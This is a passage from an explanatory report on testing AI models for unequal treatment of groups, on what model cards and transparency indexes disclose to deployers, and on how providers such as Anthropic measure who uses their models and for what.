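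The details in a test prompt can change the result. Karvonen and Marks first gave models simple hiring tasks with instructions not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these changes, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so an employer who read it wouldn't have noticed the bias.

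The direction of the gap varies between tests. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) describes a test of mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements from India. For each advertisement, the model had to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. The most balanced model chose the woman 41 percent of the time. This test differed from the American ones in its country, its models and its use of a forced choice, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

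What a test finds also depends on which groups it compares. According to *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), language models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. A provider that tested only for race and gender would have missed the penalty for disabled candidates.

### Tests on ordinary conversations

Most people who use a chatbot want help with tasks like writing an essay or a story, not choosing between applicants. Differences in treatment are harder to see in these uses because each person reads only their own answer. In 2024, OpenAI studied how ChatGPT's responses vary with a user's name and background. Outsiders couldn't have done the same study because it depended on sensitive internal data. The provider is therefore the natural organisation to run such tests, but readers have to trust its choice of conversations and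 its definition of a harmful difference.

Researchers without access to real chats can ask models for open-ended writing instead. *StereoTales* (2026) reports that leading models now do so well on stereotype-recognition tests that the tests hardly distinguish between them. Yet the stories models write still contain harmful associations, including ones about income, education and employment status.

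Models also underestimated how harmful people found the associations about those three characteristics. This is a problem for large-scale testing, because a provider can't pay people to read a million stories and will probably use a model to judge them. If that model underestimates the harm of associations about poverty, the test will miss prejudice against poor people. The provider could have people read a sample of stories for each group and check that the model's judgements match theirs equally well for every group.

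### Dividing the tests between provider and deployer

Despite their argument, Anthis and colleagues recommend tests for particular uses, designed with the people affected, and want AI tools to help extend these tests to more settings. They also warn that a model used to check another model for unfairness may have the same blind spots.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* sets out in more detail what providers and deployers should do. Providers would study how their training choices affect differences between groups, and disclose which organisations use their models so that outsiders can investigate. Deployers would test the complete system and disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the system tailors its answers to individuals, and what they use it for. Collecting data on users' groups can endanger some people, such as non-citizens,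 so companies could restrict access to those data to auditors and agencies.

The proposal doesn't require providers to remove every bias from a model. One reason is that a model that can't produce racist language may be useless for finding old deed clauses that barred people of certain races from buying homes. Deployers can prevent a harmful use without removing that ability from everyone else's model.

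The table applies this division to a letting agency that uses a model to score applicants.

| Question | Best placed to test it | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Does a name or dialect change the score? | The provider, before release | Matched applications, with several sets of instructions |
| Do the agency's own instructions create a gap? | The agency or its software supplier | The same applications, with the exact instructions the agency uses |
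| Who gets the flats when there are few of them? | The agency | Past applications, ranked for the real number of flats |
| Do staff correct the model's mistakes? | The agency | Staff decisions on the same files, with and without the score |

The agency would benefit from the provider's results only if the provider shared them. Neither would learn from these tests what happens when every agency in a city uses the same model.

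Software suppliers may also have legal reasons to test. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Nearly all of the largest American companies use the software. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated. A supplier facing such claims would want its own test results.

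### Saying exactly what the harm is

Before anyone runs these tests, someone has to decide what would count as unfair. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* breaks this decision into three questions: what the harm or benefit is, which characteristics must not affect it, and which may. People who share the characteristics that may affect it should then have the same chance of that harm or benefit, whatever their other characteristics.

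For the letting agency, the harm is a refusal. Ethnicity must not affect the decision, but the ability to pay the rent may. If the agency refuses 10 percent of applicants who can afford the rent in one ethnic group and 20 percent in another, it fails the test, even if its overall refusal rates are equal. A long address history is a harder case because it may indicate reliability, but recent migrants can't have one. The agency would have to justify using it or reduce its effect on the score.

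Many stereotype tests do not address these questions. The same paper examines three popular measures, one of which compares how positive a model's sentences are. In its example, a sentence about a friend who is a baker scores 0.97 and one about an accountant scores 0.17, a gap of 0.8. The full test repeats each prompt 50 times and compares the two sets of scores. Another measure counts words that mark a group as unusual, and the third averages emotional ratings from a word list. All three are supposed to detect stereotyping, but nobody can convert one score into another, and none has a threshold for a harmful result. An older test includes a question about whether a student's fondness for Norwegian salmon affected her choice of activities, and it is unclear whom a wrong answer would harm.

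A clear definition also keeps testers from treating every preference as discrimination. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tested favoured female managers, older workers, remote work and a four-day week. Employment law protects people from unequal treatment because of sex or age, so the first two preferences could matter in a hiring tool. A preference for remote work is an opinion about how to run an office, and most employers can ignore it.

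Running the tests costs very little. The 8,256 responses that Abdullah X analysed cost $3.08, so a provider could afford to test a dozen sensitive uses in several languages every time it changed a model. Realistic test material is much harder to get. The provider would need the instructions that letting agencies write, the kinds of applications they receive, and the number of flats they have to offer. Its customers already have this information.

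## What model cards and other documents tell deployers

Providers that have tested a model for differences between groups usually report the results to the organisations that will use it in a model card, a document published with the model that states its intended uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to publish results for each group of people as well as an overall score, and to name unsuitable uses. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its card can be short because the program can make only two kinds of error, missing a smile or detecting one that isn't there.

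Large AI companies now often publish a "system card", which covers the model together with its safeguards and can be as long as a book.

### What one system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Much of the card concerns weapons, cyberattacks and misbehaviour by the model, but it also covers some of what a distributional assessment needs.

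| What an assessor wants to know | What the card offers |
|---|---|
| Performance by group | A test of demographic bias, two multilingual tests, and a statement that quality varies by language |
| Intended and excluded uses | Mostly a reference to Anthropic's separate Usage Policy. Claude isn't intended to diagnose or treat medical conditions, and the consumer chatbot is for adults only |
| Affected people | Tests on conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child abuse. The contents list has no heading for hiring, lending or housing |

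The bias test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which covers age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the model has to say which one was forgetful. The text doesn't give the answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". A second version adds facts that settle the question. Anthropic reports the model's accuracy on both versions and a bias score, which is near zero if the errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them. An employer could learn from these results whether the model assumes that old people are forgetful, but not how it would rank older applicants' CVs.

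The mental health results are more useful to a deployer because they show how much the model's behavior depends on the product around it. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60 percent of the time when testers used it without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything. In Anthropic's own chatbot, which has such instructions, the figure was 94 percent. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 points, but the 34-point gap is larger than both combined. A hospital that builds a patient helpline on the model with its own instructions will get a different result, which it has to measure itself. Anthropic advises developers of such products to add safeguards comparable to its own.

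### Following one fact to a hospital

Suppose a software firm uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that reads emergency patients' descriptions of their symptoms and rates how urgent they are. A public hospital wants to buy the tool, and some of its patients write in Somali. The hospital needs to know how often the tool misses an urgent case in each language. Suppose it misses 3 in 100 urgent cases in English and 9 in 100 in Somali. If the hospital has 500 urgent cases a year in Somali, the tool will miss 45 of them, compared with 15 if it missed them at the English rate.

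If the firm built the tool on Fable 5.1, it could read in the card that "Output quality varies by language" and look up the two multilingual scores. Both come from multiple-choice exams, which don't test whether the model recognises a heart attack in a hurried message.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the model's provider to give the software firm more information than that, but mostly about other matters. The provider's documentation must help firms building on the model to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. The table traces the information from this documentation to the hospital, using the Act as adopted in 2024.

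| Step | What the Act requires | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider to software firm | Intended tasks, usage policy, technical formats, and the type and origin of the training data | Error rates for any group of people |
| Software firm to hospital | Instructions, including performance for particular groups where appropriate | Results for the hospital's own patients |
| Hospital to regulator | An assessment that names the affected groups and their specific risks | The number of urgent cases missed in each language |

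The second row applies because Annex III lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, though the duties for high-risk uses don't start until December 2027. The software firm will then have to consider whether it should report results for Somali speakers, but the list of what the model's provider must give it doesn't include such results. The firm could argue that a known weakness in Somali is one of the "limits" the provider must tell it about. But if the provider never tested the model on symptoms described in Somali, it will have no results to share, and the firm will have to run the test itself.

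Regulators can ask for more than customers get, including the provider's methods for detecting bias in its training data. Providers that follow the EU's Code of Practice record all this on a Model Documentation Form, which marks who may receive each item. The hospital isn't a recipient, because Article 53 concerns firms that build systems, not organisations that use them. It must get the information from the software firm, which may have agreed to keep some of it confidential.

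### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose publicly. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern how a company builds its model, 30 the model itself, and 36 what happens after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their reports, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

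The mean score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The averages for some of the subjects an assessor would care about were:

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Risks of the model | 32% |
| Impact | 29% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Properties of the training data | 15% |

All 13 companies disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit, but none gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model. A letting agency can therefore find out whether a provider allows tenant screening much more easily than a tenants' union can find out how many agencies use the model for this.

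A company could get a perfect score on usage and impact without disclosing most of what a distributional assessment requires. The five usage indicators cover the amount of use, the channels of use, the kinds of request, the countries, and how long the company keeps the data. The seven impact indicators cover the main products built on the model, the number of people who use the company's own products, the split between consumers and businesses, the largest business and government customers, and an assessment of benefits. None of the indicators covers who was harmed, such as patients whose urgent messages the model missed.

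Companies can also earn points for admitting that they don't know something, if they name someone who does. IBM and Writer, two of the highest scorers on these subjects, told the researchers that they lack information from deployers about how heavily customers use their models and for what. Their scores are a fair reward for candour, but they aren't evidence that the usage data exist.

The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the rest became stricter. The set of companies and the reporting method also changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies approached agreed to write a report, compared with 74 percent in 2024. This matters because companies' own reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers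 compiled, partly because companies can reveal things that outsiders can't find.

Rising impact scores may not mean that companies disclose more about whom their models affect. The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) reported an average impact score of 11 percent and found that no company disclosed which market sectors, people or places its model affected. The average rose to 15 percent in 2024 and 29 percent in 2025, but the 2025 edition kept only one of the earlier impact indicators and replaced direct questions about affected sectors with easier ones about products and customers.

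Some companies did disclose less, regardless of the indicators used. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems caught misuse and when OpenAI warned, suspended or banned users, while the card for o3, a later model, contained little more than a remark that the model can refuse to generate some images. A reader needs the kind of detail in the GPT-4 card to judge whether a ban on tenant screening would work.

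The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. A 2026 edition could show whether the EU's rules have made a difference, since the Code of Practice came out when most of the 2025 work was already under way. The researchers expect the clearest improvement in training data, because the AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of it. The Act requires little other public disclosure, and the Code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document for regulators and customers.

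### Documenting what happens after release

A model card published on release day can't cover what happens afterwards. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, therefore proposed four practices for documenting a model's effects once people are using it. It consulted more than 30 organisations and experts for the original report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*. It focused on model providers because they are well placed to collect and combine the information.

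Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to judge the progress of 13 providers. The middle column shows how each practice applies to the hospital.

| Practice | What the hospital could learn | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Whether other hospitals use the model for triage | Significant | Limited or moderate |
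| Support research on effects on society | Whether patients elsewhere waited longer or shorter | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Whether the model has missed emergencies before | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | What patients and nurses complain about | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two ratings for the rest because the organisation's web page lists both. The ratings are rather coarse, and they describe progress over a year, so a provider could make "significant" progress and still publish very little.

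Partnership on AI found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and what it may do to jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. A list of incidents can't fill that gap because few readers will know how many cases the incidents came from. Ten missed emergencies, for example, would be much more alarming among 1,000 urgent messages than among a million. Providers also put more effort into collecting feedback on security flaws than on broader safety concerns. A provider may have a form for researchers who trick a model into revealing private data, but none for patients who waited too long for help.

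The organisation also worries that, under new laws and voluntary agreements, information increasingly goes to governments in private. Security may justify withholding some details, but not a table of error rates by language, which the hospital needs.

### Whether anyone reads, checks or acts on them

Length alone probably keeps many deployers from reading a system card properly. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blogger who reviews each new card admits to skipping parts of one that ran to 319 pages. A hospital's purchasing officer has less time and practice, and also has to keep up with new versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the release date of Fable 5.2 as 9 November, which was ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1.

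Business customers seem to want documentation, though. In the 2025 index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks more questions. Four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored below average. *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025) also supports the idea, reporting from interviews that developers often gave social disclosures low priority unless these helped sell the product or the law required them. A hospital may therefore be more likely to get results broken down by language if it makes them a condition of purchase than if it searches the provider's website.

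Outsiders can check some of the results. BBQ is public, so a university with access to a model can rerun it. But Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. In the 2025 index, only two of the 13 companies published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a good score on a public test may partly reflect memorized answers.

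A result can also be easy to check but uninformative. In its report for the index, IBM scored one of its models 0.85 on a discrimination test where higher is better. The hospital can't tell from that number which patients the model might fail, or what would happen to them. And it can't easily compare providers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that companies rarely report results on responsible-AI tests for their most advanced models, and that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness over time. *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* finds that companies' reporting on bias has declined, while academics and nonprofits cover it more broadly and rigorously. The hospital might do better to look for an independent study than to read the card.

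In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian research centre compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they were. The centre didn't test the models. Such a review can help a hospital decide which claims to trust, but it can't supply an error rate missing from the card.

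There is some evidence that the work that goes into a model card changes what providers do. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes described self-harm as a way of coping, so the company rewrote the chatbot's instructions, which partly fixed the problem. Anthropic might have done the same without publishing anything, but having to publish results gives a company an extra reason to improve them.

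Evidence about deployers' decisions is much weaker. Researchers could ask 60 hospital buyers to choose between two triage tools, showing half of them the results by language and the other half only the overall scores. If both halves chose the same tool, publishing the results by language would have done little for Somali-speaking patients. The format might matter as much as the content. Two pages on one sensitive use would probably help a buyer more than another 50 pages in the model card. They would list the model version, the groups tested, the groups not tested and the errors found.

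### When somebody changes the model

A card describes the model its provider tested. If the provider publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and alter the model. The software firm might train it further on 20,000 past triage decisions, in which nurses may have underrated symptoms described in poor English. The firm might also compress the model to run on cheaper computers. Either change could affect some groups more than others, but the original card would still list the results from before the change.

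The original provider may never hear of the change. Partnership on AI reports that guidance on documenting the effects of open models is so hard to follow that it reduces reporting. The AI Act also exempts providers of free and open-source models from Article 53's documentation duties, unless a model poses systemic risk. Openness doesn't guarantee good public documentation either. Alibaba and DeepSeek release their models' weights, yet they scored 26 and 32 in the 2025 index.

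But with open weights, the software firm can keep one version for years and let the hospital test that version on its own past cases, without sending patients' messages to the model's provider. If the firm instead sells access to a model that runs on the provider's computers, the provider may update it soon after the hospital finishes testing. The hospital should then ask for a contract that requires notice of each change and time to repeat the tests in English and Somali.

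## Measuring who uses a model and for what

Providers publish a model card before most customers have decided how to use the model. Once people start using it, a provider that runs the model on its own computers has a record of nearly everything they type, so it can measure use instead of guessing. In the hypothetical example of tutoring and tenant screening, it could learn whether screening accounts for 10 or 40 percent of use. But the records contain many details about illnesses, debts and business secrets, and there are far too many records for people to read.

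*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, a system in which AI models read the chats and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of chats. The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 chats would cost about $49, which a large provider can easily afford.

### From a chat to a published figure

If a landlord pastes a payslip into a chatbot and asks whether the applicant can afford the rent, a usage report can count that chat only if it is in the sample. Anthropic's early reports each drew on about a million chats, usually from a single week. Chance has little effect on a sample that large. If tenant screening made up 10 percent of all chats, its share of the sample would almost always be between 9.9 and 10.1 percent.

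The choice of which users and which week to sample matters much more. The 2024 study left out business customers, so it would have missed a letting agency with a company account. Coursework fell from 19 percent of chats in November 2025 to 12 percent in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Anthropic has since begun sampling every day. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) finds that personal use rises from about 35 percent of chats on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. It also finds that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May.

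Next, a model writes a short summary of each chat, with instructions to leave out private details. The landlord's might read "assess whether a rental applicant can afford a flat". When Anthropic's staff checked 200 summaries, they judged 96 percent of them accurate, and 93 percent of those from chats picked at random. Most mistakes came from long chats about several topics, where the summary left some requests out. If the landlord had first asked about a broken boiler, the summary might have left out the screening.

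The system then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups summaries with similar numbers, and has a model write a title for each group. On average, 3 percent of the chats in a group didn't clearly belong there. In a test of the whole process on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, Clio assigned 94 percent to the correct topic out of 20 broad ones. Accuracy ranged from 95 percent in English to 93 percent in Georgian. These results are encouraging, but Claude both wrote and sorted the test chats, and real chats are probably messier.

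Small error rates can badly distort the estimated share of a rare use. Suppose 1,000 chats in a million are about tenant screening. If a classifier finds 95 percent of them but also wrongly labels 0.5 percent of the other chats as screening, it will flag 950 real cases and 4,995 false ones. The estimated share would be about 0.6 percent, six times the true figure.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few chats or too few accounts, and another model removes any group description that still contains private information. In a trial on 5,000 chats, about 10 percent of the original chats contained private information, compared with 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. But the minimums for chats and accounts also hide small groups of users, including some that an assessor would most want to find.

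Anthropic publishes many of the results in its Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets. It matches chats to O*NET, a US government list of occupations and their tasks, and breaks the results down by country. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, report that 2.7 percent of chats in the February 2026 data had no task classification at the global level. In the country figures, the share was 29.4 percent, mainly because Anthropic hides tasks that fall below a minimum number of chats in a country.

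Publishing only the tasks that reach a minimum number of chats can make a small country look more specialised than it is. Suppose the sample contains 300 chats from one country, with 120 about software and 10 about each of 18 other tasks. If a task needs at least 15 chats to appear, the published figures will show software alone, even though it accounts for only 40 percent of the country's chats.

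### How private the results are

Even with these layers, some private information can leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the invented patient chats they targeted. In August 2026 Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude usage data, and reported that an independent audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, because wider access gives more people a reason and an opportunity to attempt an attack.

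They want systems with formal privacy guarantees. A common method is to add random noise to the published counts, so that including or omitting any one person barely changes the results. If the noise is typically about 50, a count of 100,000 remains accurate but a count of 60 becomes useless. Stronger privacy requires more noise, which makes distributional assessment harder because the figures for small groups become unreliable first.

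### What the Economic Index has found

To compare places of different sizes, Anthropic uses a ratio called the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

usage index = place's share of Claude use ÷ place's share of working-age population

For example, Anthropic's January report (2026) found that the five US states with the most Claude use accounted for about 50 percent of American use and 38 percent of the country's working-age people. Their combined index was 50 ÷ 38, or about 1.3, so they used Claude about 30 percent more than their share of the working-age population would suggest.

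The index is relative, so if use doubled everywhere, every place's index would stay the same, and a country's index can fall while its people use Claude more. The index also depends on knowing where users are, which some services can disguise.

| Report | Chats from | Main findings on distribution |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | Use rises with national income; poorer countries concentrate on coding |
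| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Gaps between countries are stable; US states are converging quickly |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Gaps between countries widen slightly; US states converge more slowly; tasks shift towards lower-wage work |
| June 2026 | Continuous sampling in spring 2026 | The newest users bring lower-wage tasks; a survey adds data on gender and expectations |

The June report appears to be the newest, since Anthropic's data page was last updated on 26 June. The report doesn't compare countries again, so the February figures are still the latest country comparison.

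*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) published the first country figures. Its index of Claude use per working-age person was about 4.6 for Singapore and 0.2 for Nigeria, so a working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much on average as one in Nigeria. According to Anthropic's summary of the report, a 1 percent higher income per person was associated with a 0.7 percent higher index across countries.

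People in richer and poorer countries also used Claude differently. Coding made up more than half of use in India, but about a third worldwide. After adjusting for the mix of tasks, people in countries with less use were more likely to hand over a whole task, while those in countries with more use tended to work through it with Claude. In the November data, coursework had its highest share in the poorest countries and personal use in the richest. Anthropic's explanation is that the first users in a country are often programmers and students, and casual users come later. That seems plausible, but it means the Indian figures describe an unusual minority of Indians.

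Differences in Claude use between US states shrank quickly at first. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when use per person is the same in every state, fell from 0.37 in August 2025 to 0.32 in November. Anthropic modelled the change by raising each state's index to a fixed power every three months. With its simple estimate of 0.77 for that power, an index of 2 would fall to 1.7 after three months and 1.1 after two years. Using this kind of calculation, the company estimated that states would reach equal use in two to five years.

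One short interval is weak evidence for such a forecast. Random error alone can make states seem to converge, because a state whose August figure was too high by chance will probably look lower in November. Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate to between five and nine years in its March report. Meanwhile, the 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45 to 48 percent.

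The March report also found that the average value of a task on Claude's consumer service fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour in three months. Anthropic values a task by the hourly wage of American workers who do it. The average fell partly because programmers moved to other Anthropic products and more people asked about sports results and the weather, so the fall doesn't show that low-paid workers had begun to benefit.

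Results can also depend on which model classifies the chats. In the August 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 49 percent of chats as automated, meaning that users handed over the task, while an older model classified 45 percent that way. Anthropic announced that automation had overtaken collaboration, by 49 to 47 percent, but that two-point lead was smaller than the four-point difference between the classifiers. By November, collaboration was ahead again.

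### The argument over inequality

In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on the Index under the headline "Rich countries' greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns". The blog post *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objected that the company's research didn't support this claim. Anthropic had measured use of one consumer chatbot and hadn't estimated how AI affected any country's output, wages or growth. People in a country with little Claude use might prefer ChatGPT.

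These objections are sound, though the newspaper's headline accurately attributed a warning about a risk to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) had already quoted the company's statement that AI's benefits might concentrate in rich regions if productivity gains were larger where adoption was higher. However, readers could easily mistake the warning in the headline for a finding.

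The blog post's statistical argument is less convincing. Its author split the countries into three income groups and found that, excluding the Seychelles, an extreme outlier, income explained only about 17 percent of the variation in use among middle-income countries. But splitting countries by income removes most of the income differences within each group. Similarly, age explains little of the variation in height among nine-year-olds but most of it among children aged two to sixteen. Even within the middle group, use rose by 0.44 percent for each 1 percent increase in income, compared with 0.71 percent in Anthropic's estimate for all countries.

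The post also reported that median use grew between August and November by 26 percent in high-income countries, 22 percent in low-income ones and 14 percent in middle-income ones. Together with the February figures, this gives some reason to think that the gap in Claude use is widening, but it doesn't show that the gap in living standards is widening too.

Press coverage of the March report raised inequality again. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* adds that this could widen the gap. In the report's data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, as judged by Claude itself and after adjusting for task, country and other factors. They may have learned from practice, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, leaving the more successful ones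 in the data.

### What other companies' studies add

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which draws on OpenAI's data, found that by mid-2025 more than 70 percent of consumer messages were unrelated to work and only about 4 percent concerned programming. On Claude in February 2026, 45 percent of chats were for work and 35 percent involved computer and mathematical tasks. One study counts messages and the other counts chats, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. An assessor therefore can't assume that one company's pattern of use applies to another's model.

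OpenAI's researchers also guessed users' gender from their first names, and slightly more than half of the users they could classify had typically feminine names. In Anthropic's June survey, women made up 12 percent of respondents. The survey included only fairly frequent users who chose to answer, so it doesn't establish the share of women among all Claude users. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) extends the ChatGPT evidence to organisations.

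*Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025), a Microsoft study of 200,000 chats with its Copilot assistant, separates what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. Somebody who asks how to print a document is trying to operate office equipment, while the chatbot is teaching. A system that assigns one occupation to each chat has to choose between the two activities, and the choice affects who seems to benefit.

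### The IMF paper's estimate of time saved

Fan and Nguyen used five waves of the Economic Index, from January 2025 to February 2026, to estimate the value of the time people save with AI and which occupations save it. For each task, they multiplied four numbers:

value of time saved = share of chats × total AI chats × hours saved per chat × hourly wage

Their worked example is modifying existing software, which made up 4.28 percent of classified chats in February 2026. They assumed 800 million AI chats a week across all platforms, which gives about 34 million chats on this task. Each saved an estimated 3.24 hours, or 111 million hours a week. At an American programmer's average wage of $50.89 an hour, that time is worth $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

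The main estimate values the time saved at each country's own wages. Across all tasks in 86 countries, it comes to $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of those countries' combined GDP. High-income countries account for 96 percent of the total. The time saved is worth 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income countries.

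The total is very uncertain. Anthropic doesn't publish user numbers, so Fan and Nguyen started from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly users. They assumed that half of them use Claude on a given day and have three chats each, which makes about 200 million chats a week. They also assumed that Claude has a quarter of the market for professional use. Other reasonable assumptions give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The hours saved are also Claude's estimates rather than measurements.

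These problems affect the total much more than the split between occupations. The paper describes the split with a concentration index that runs from −1 to +1. The index is positive if the time saved is concentrated in better-paid occupations, and zero if it matches each occupation's share of employment. It was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. In the United States, professionals made up 23 percent of workers but accounted for 84 percent of the time saved. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It tended to fall faster in countries where English is an official language.

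The concentration index can attribute gains to the wrong people, because it uses the occupation associated with the task, not the user's occupation. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to explain a contract may count as a lawyer saving time. A pupil who gets help with homework may count as a teacher saving two and a half hours. In both cases someone who couldn't afford a professional has gained, but the index records a gain for the professional. Anthropic's survey suggests that such mismatches are common, since managers made up 23 percent of respondents while management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions.

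Hidden tasks may also inflate the index in poorer countries. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, every classified chat fell into a single broad occupational group. Some of these countries probably had clerks and shop workers who used Claude, but too few for Anthropic to publish their tasks. Fan and Nguyen assume that the hidden chats resemble the visible ones. If the hidden chats more often involve low-wage tasks, the gains in those countries are less concentrated than the paper reports.

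The paper doesn't claim to measure who is better off. It leaves out job losses, falling wages and the cost of AI, and takes no position on whether workers or employers keep the value of the time saved.

### Who and what the records leave out

No count of Claude users by income or gender will include the rental applicant whose payslip the landlord pasted into Claude, because she isn't a user. She appears in the data, if at all, as part of a group of chats about rent.

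Another large gap is use inside other firms' products. Anthropic samples requests that business customers' programs send directly to its models. In August 2025, 77 percent of these showed automation, compared with about half of consumer chats. But the sample doesn't include customers who reach the model through another company's cloud service. If a property-software firm sends 10,000 rental applications a month for scoring, Anthropic may see the task without knowing which cities the applicants live in or what the letting agencies do with the scores.

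A developer that publishes a model's weights for download may not be able to see who uses the model or for what. A letting agency, for example, can run it on its own computers, leaving no record outside the agency. Published usage figures therefore come mostly from companies that don't release their models' weights, and may miss users who chose an open model for privacy or because it was cheaper.

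Chat records usually don't include traits such as ethnicity or disability either. A provider can infer some of them, as OpenAI did with names, but its guesses will be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Collecting the traits directly would create a database of sensitive information about people who only wanted to use the model. A voluntary survey is probably better. Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey answers to samples of the respondents' sessions and found that women handed over whole tasks about 7 percentage points less often than men in similar occupations. Surveys like this could show how groups of users differ if the company recruited enough people from small groups and corrected for who chose to answer.

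A record of use also doesn't show whether the use helped. In the June survey, 86 percent of respondents said AI had made them faster, but people who get little from a product tend to stop using it, so the survey may have missed them. A tenant may end a chat about a deposit dispute by thanking the model, then lose the case because the advice was wrong.

### Collecting figures from hosts and distributors

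The 2025 California report on frontier AI policy called for hosting companies to share adoption figures. These would help fill the gap in usage data for open models, because a hosting company sees activity that the developer doesn't.

Hosts can measure different things depending on the service they provide. A download site can count how often a file is downloaded, but this is a poor measure of use. One firm may download a model once and use it to serve a million people, while another's software may download it 500 times during testing. A cloud company that runs the model knows how much text it processes for each customer, and usually what business the customer is in. It could report, for example, that letting agencies and property firms account for 3 percent of a model's activity without reading any rental applications. But it would have to ask those firms whether they were using the model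 to score tenants or write advertisements.

Asking customers how they use a model is less intrusive than reading their chats. A host could have large customers choose from a short list of sensitive uses when they sign up, and confirm their answer once a year. Some would choose the wrong category, by mistake or to avoid attention, so the host would need to check a few of the answers. Small customers could skip the form, although many small agencies together may affect as many tenants as one large firm.

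Companies will object that usage figures reveal their business to competitors, and Tamkin and colleagues give this as one reason providers keep such data to themselves. The objection is reasonable for exact, current figures about individual customers, but much weaker for a range, such as "1 to 5 percent of activity is in housing", published after a six-month delay.

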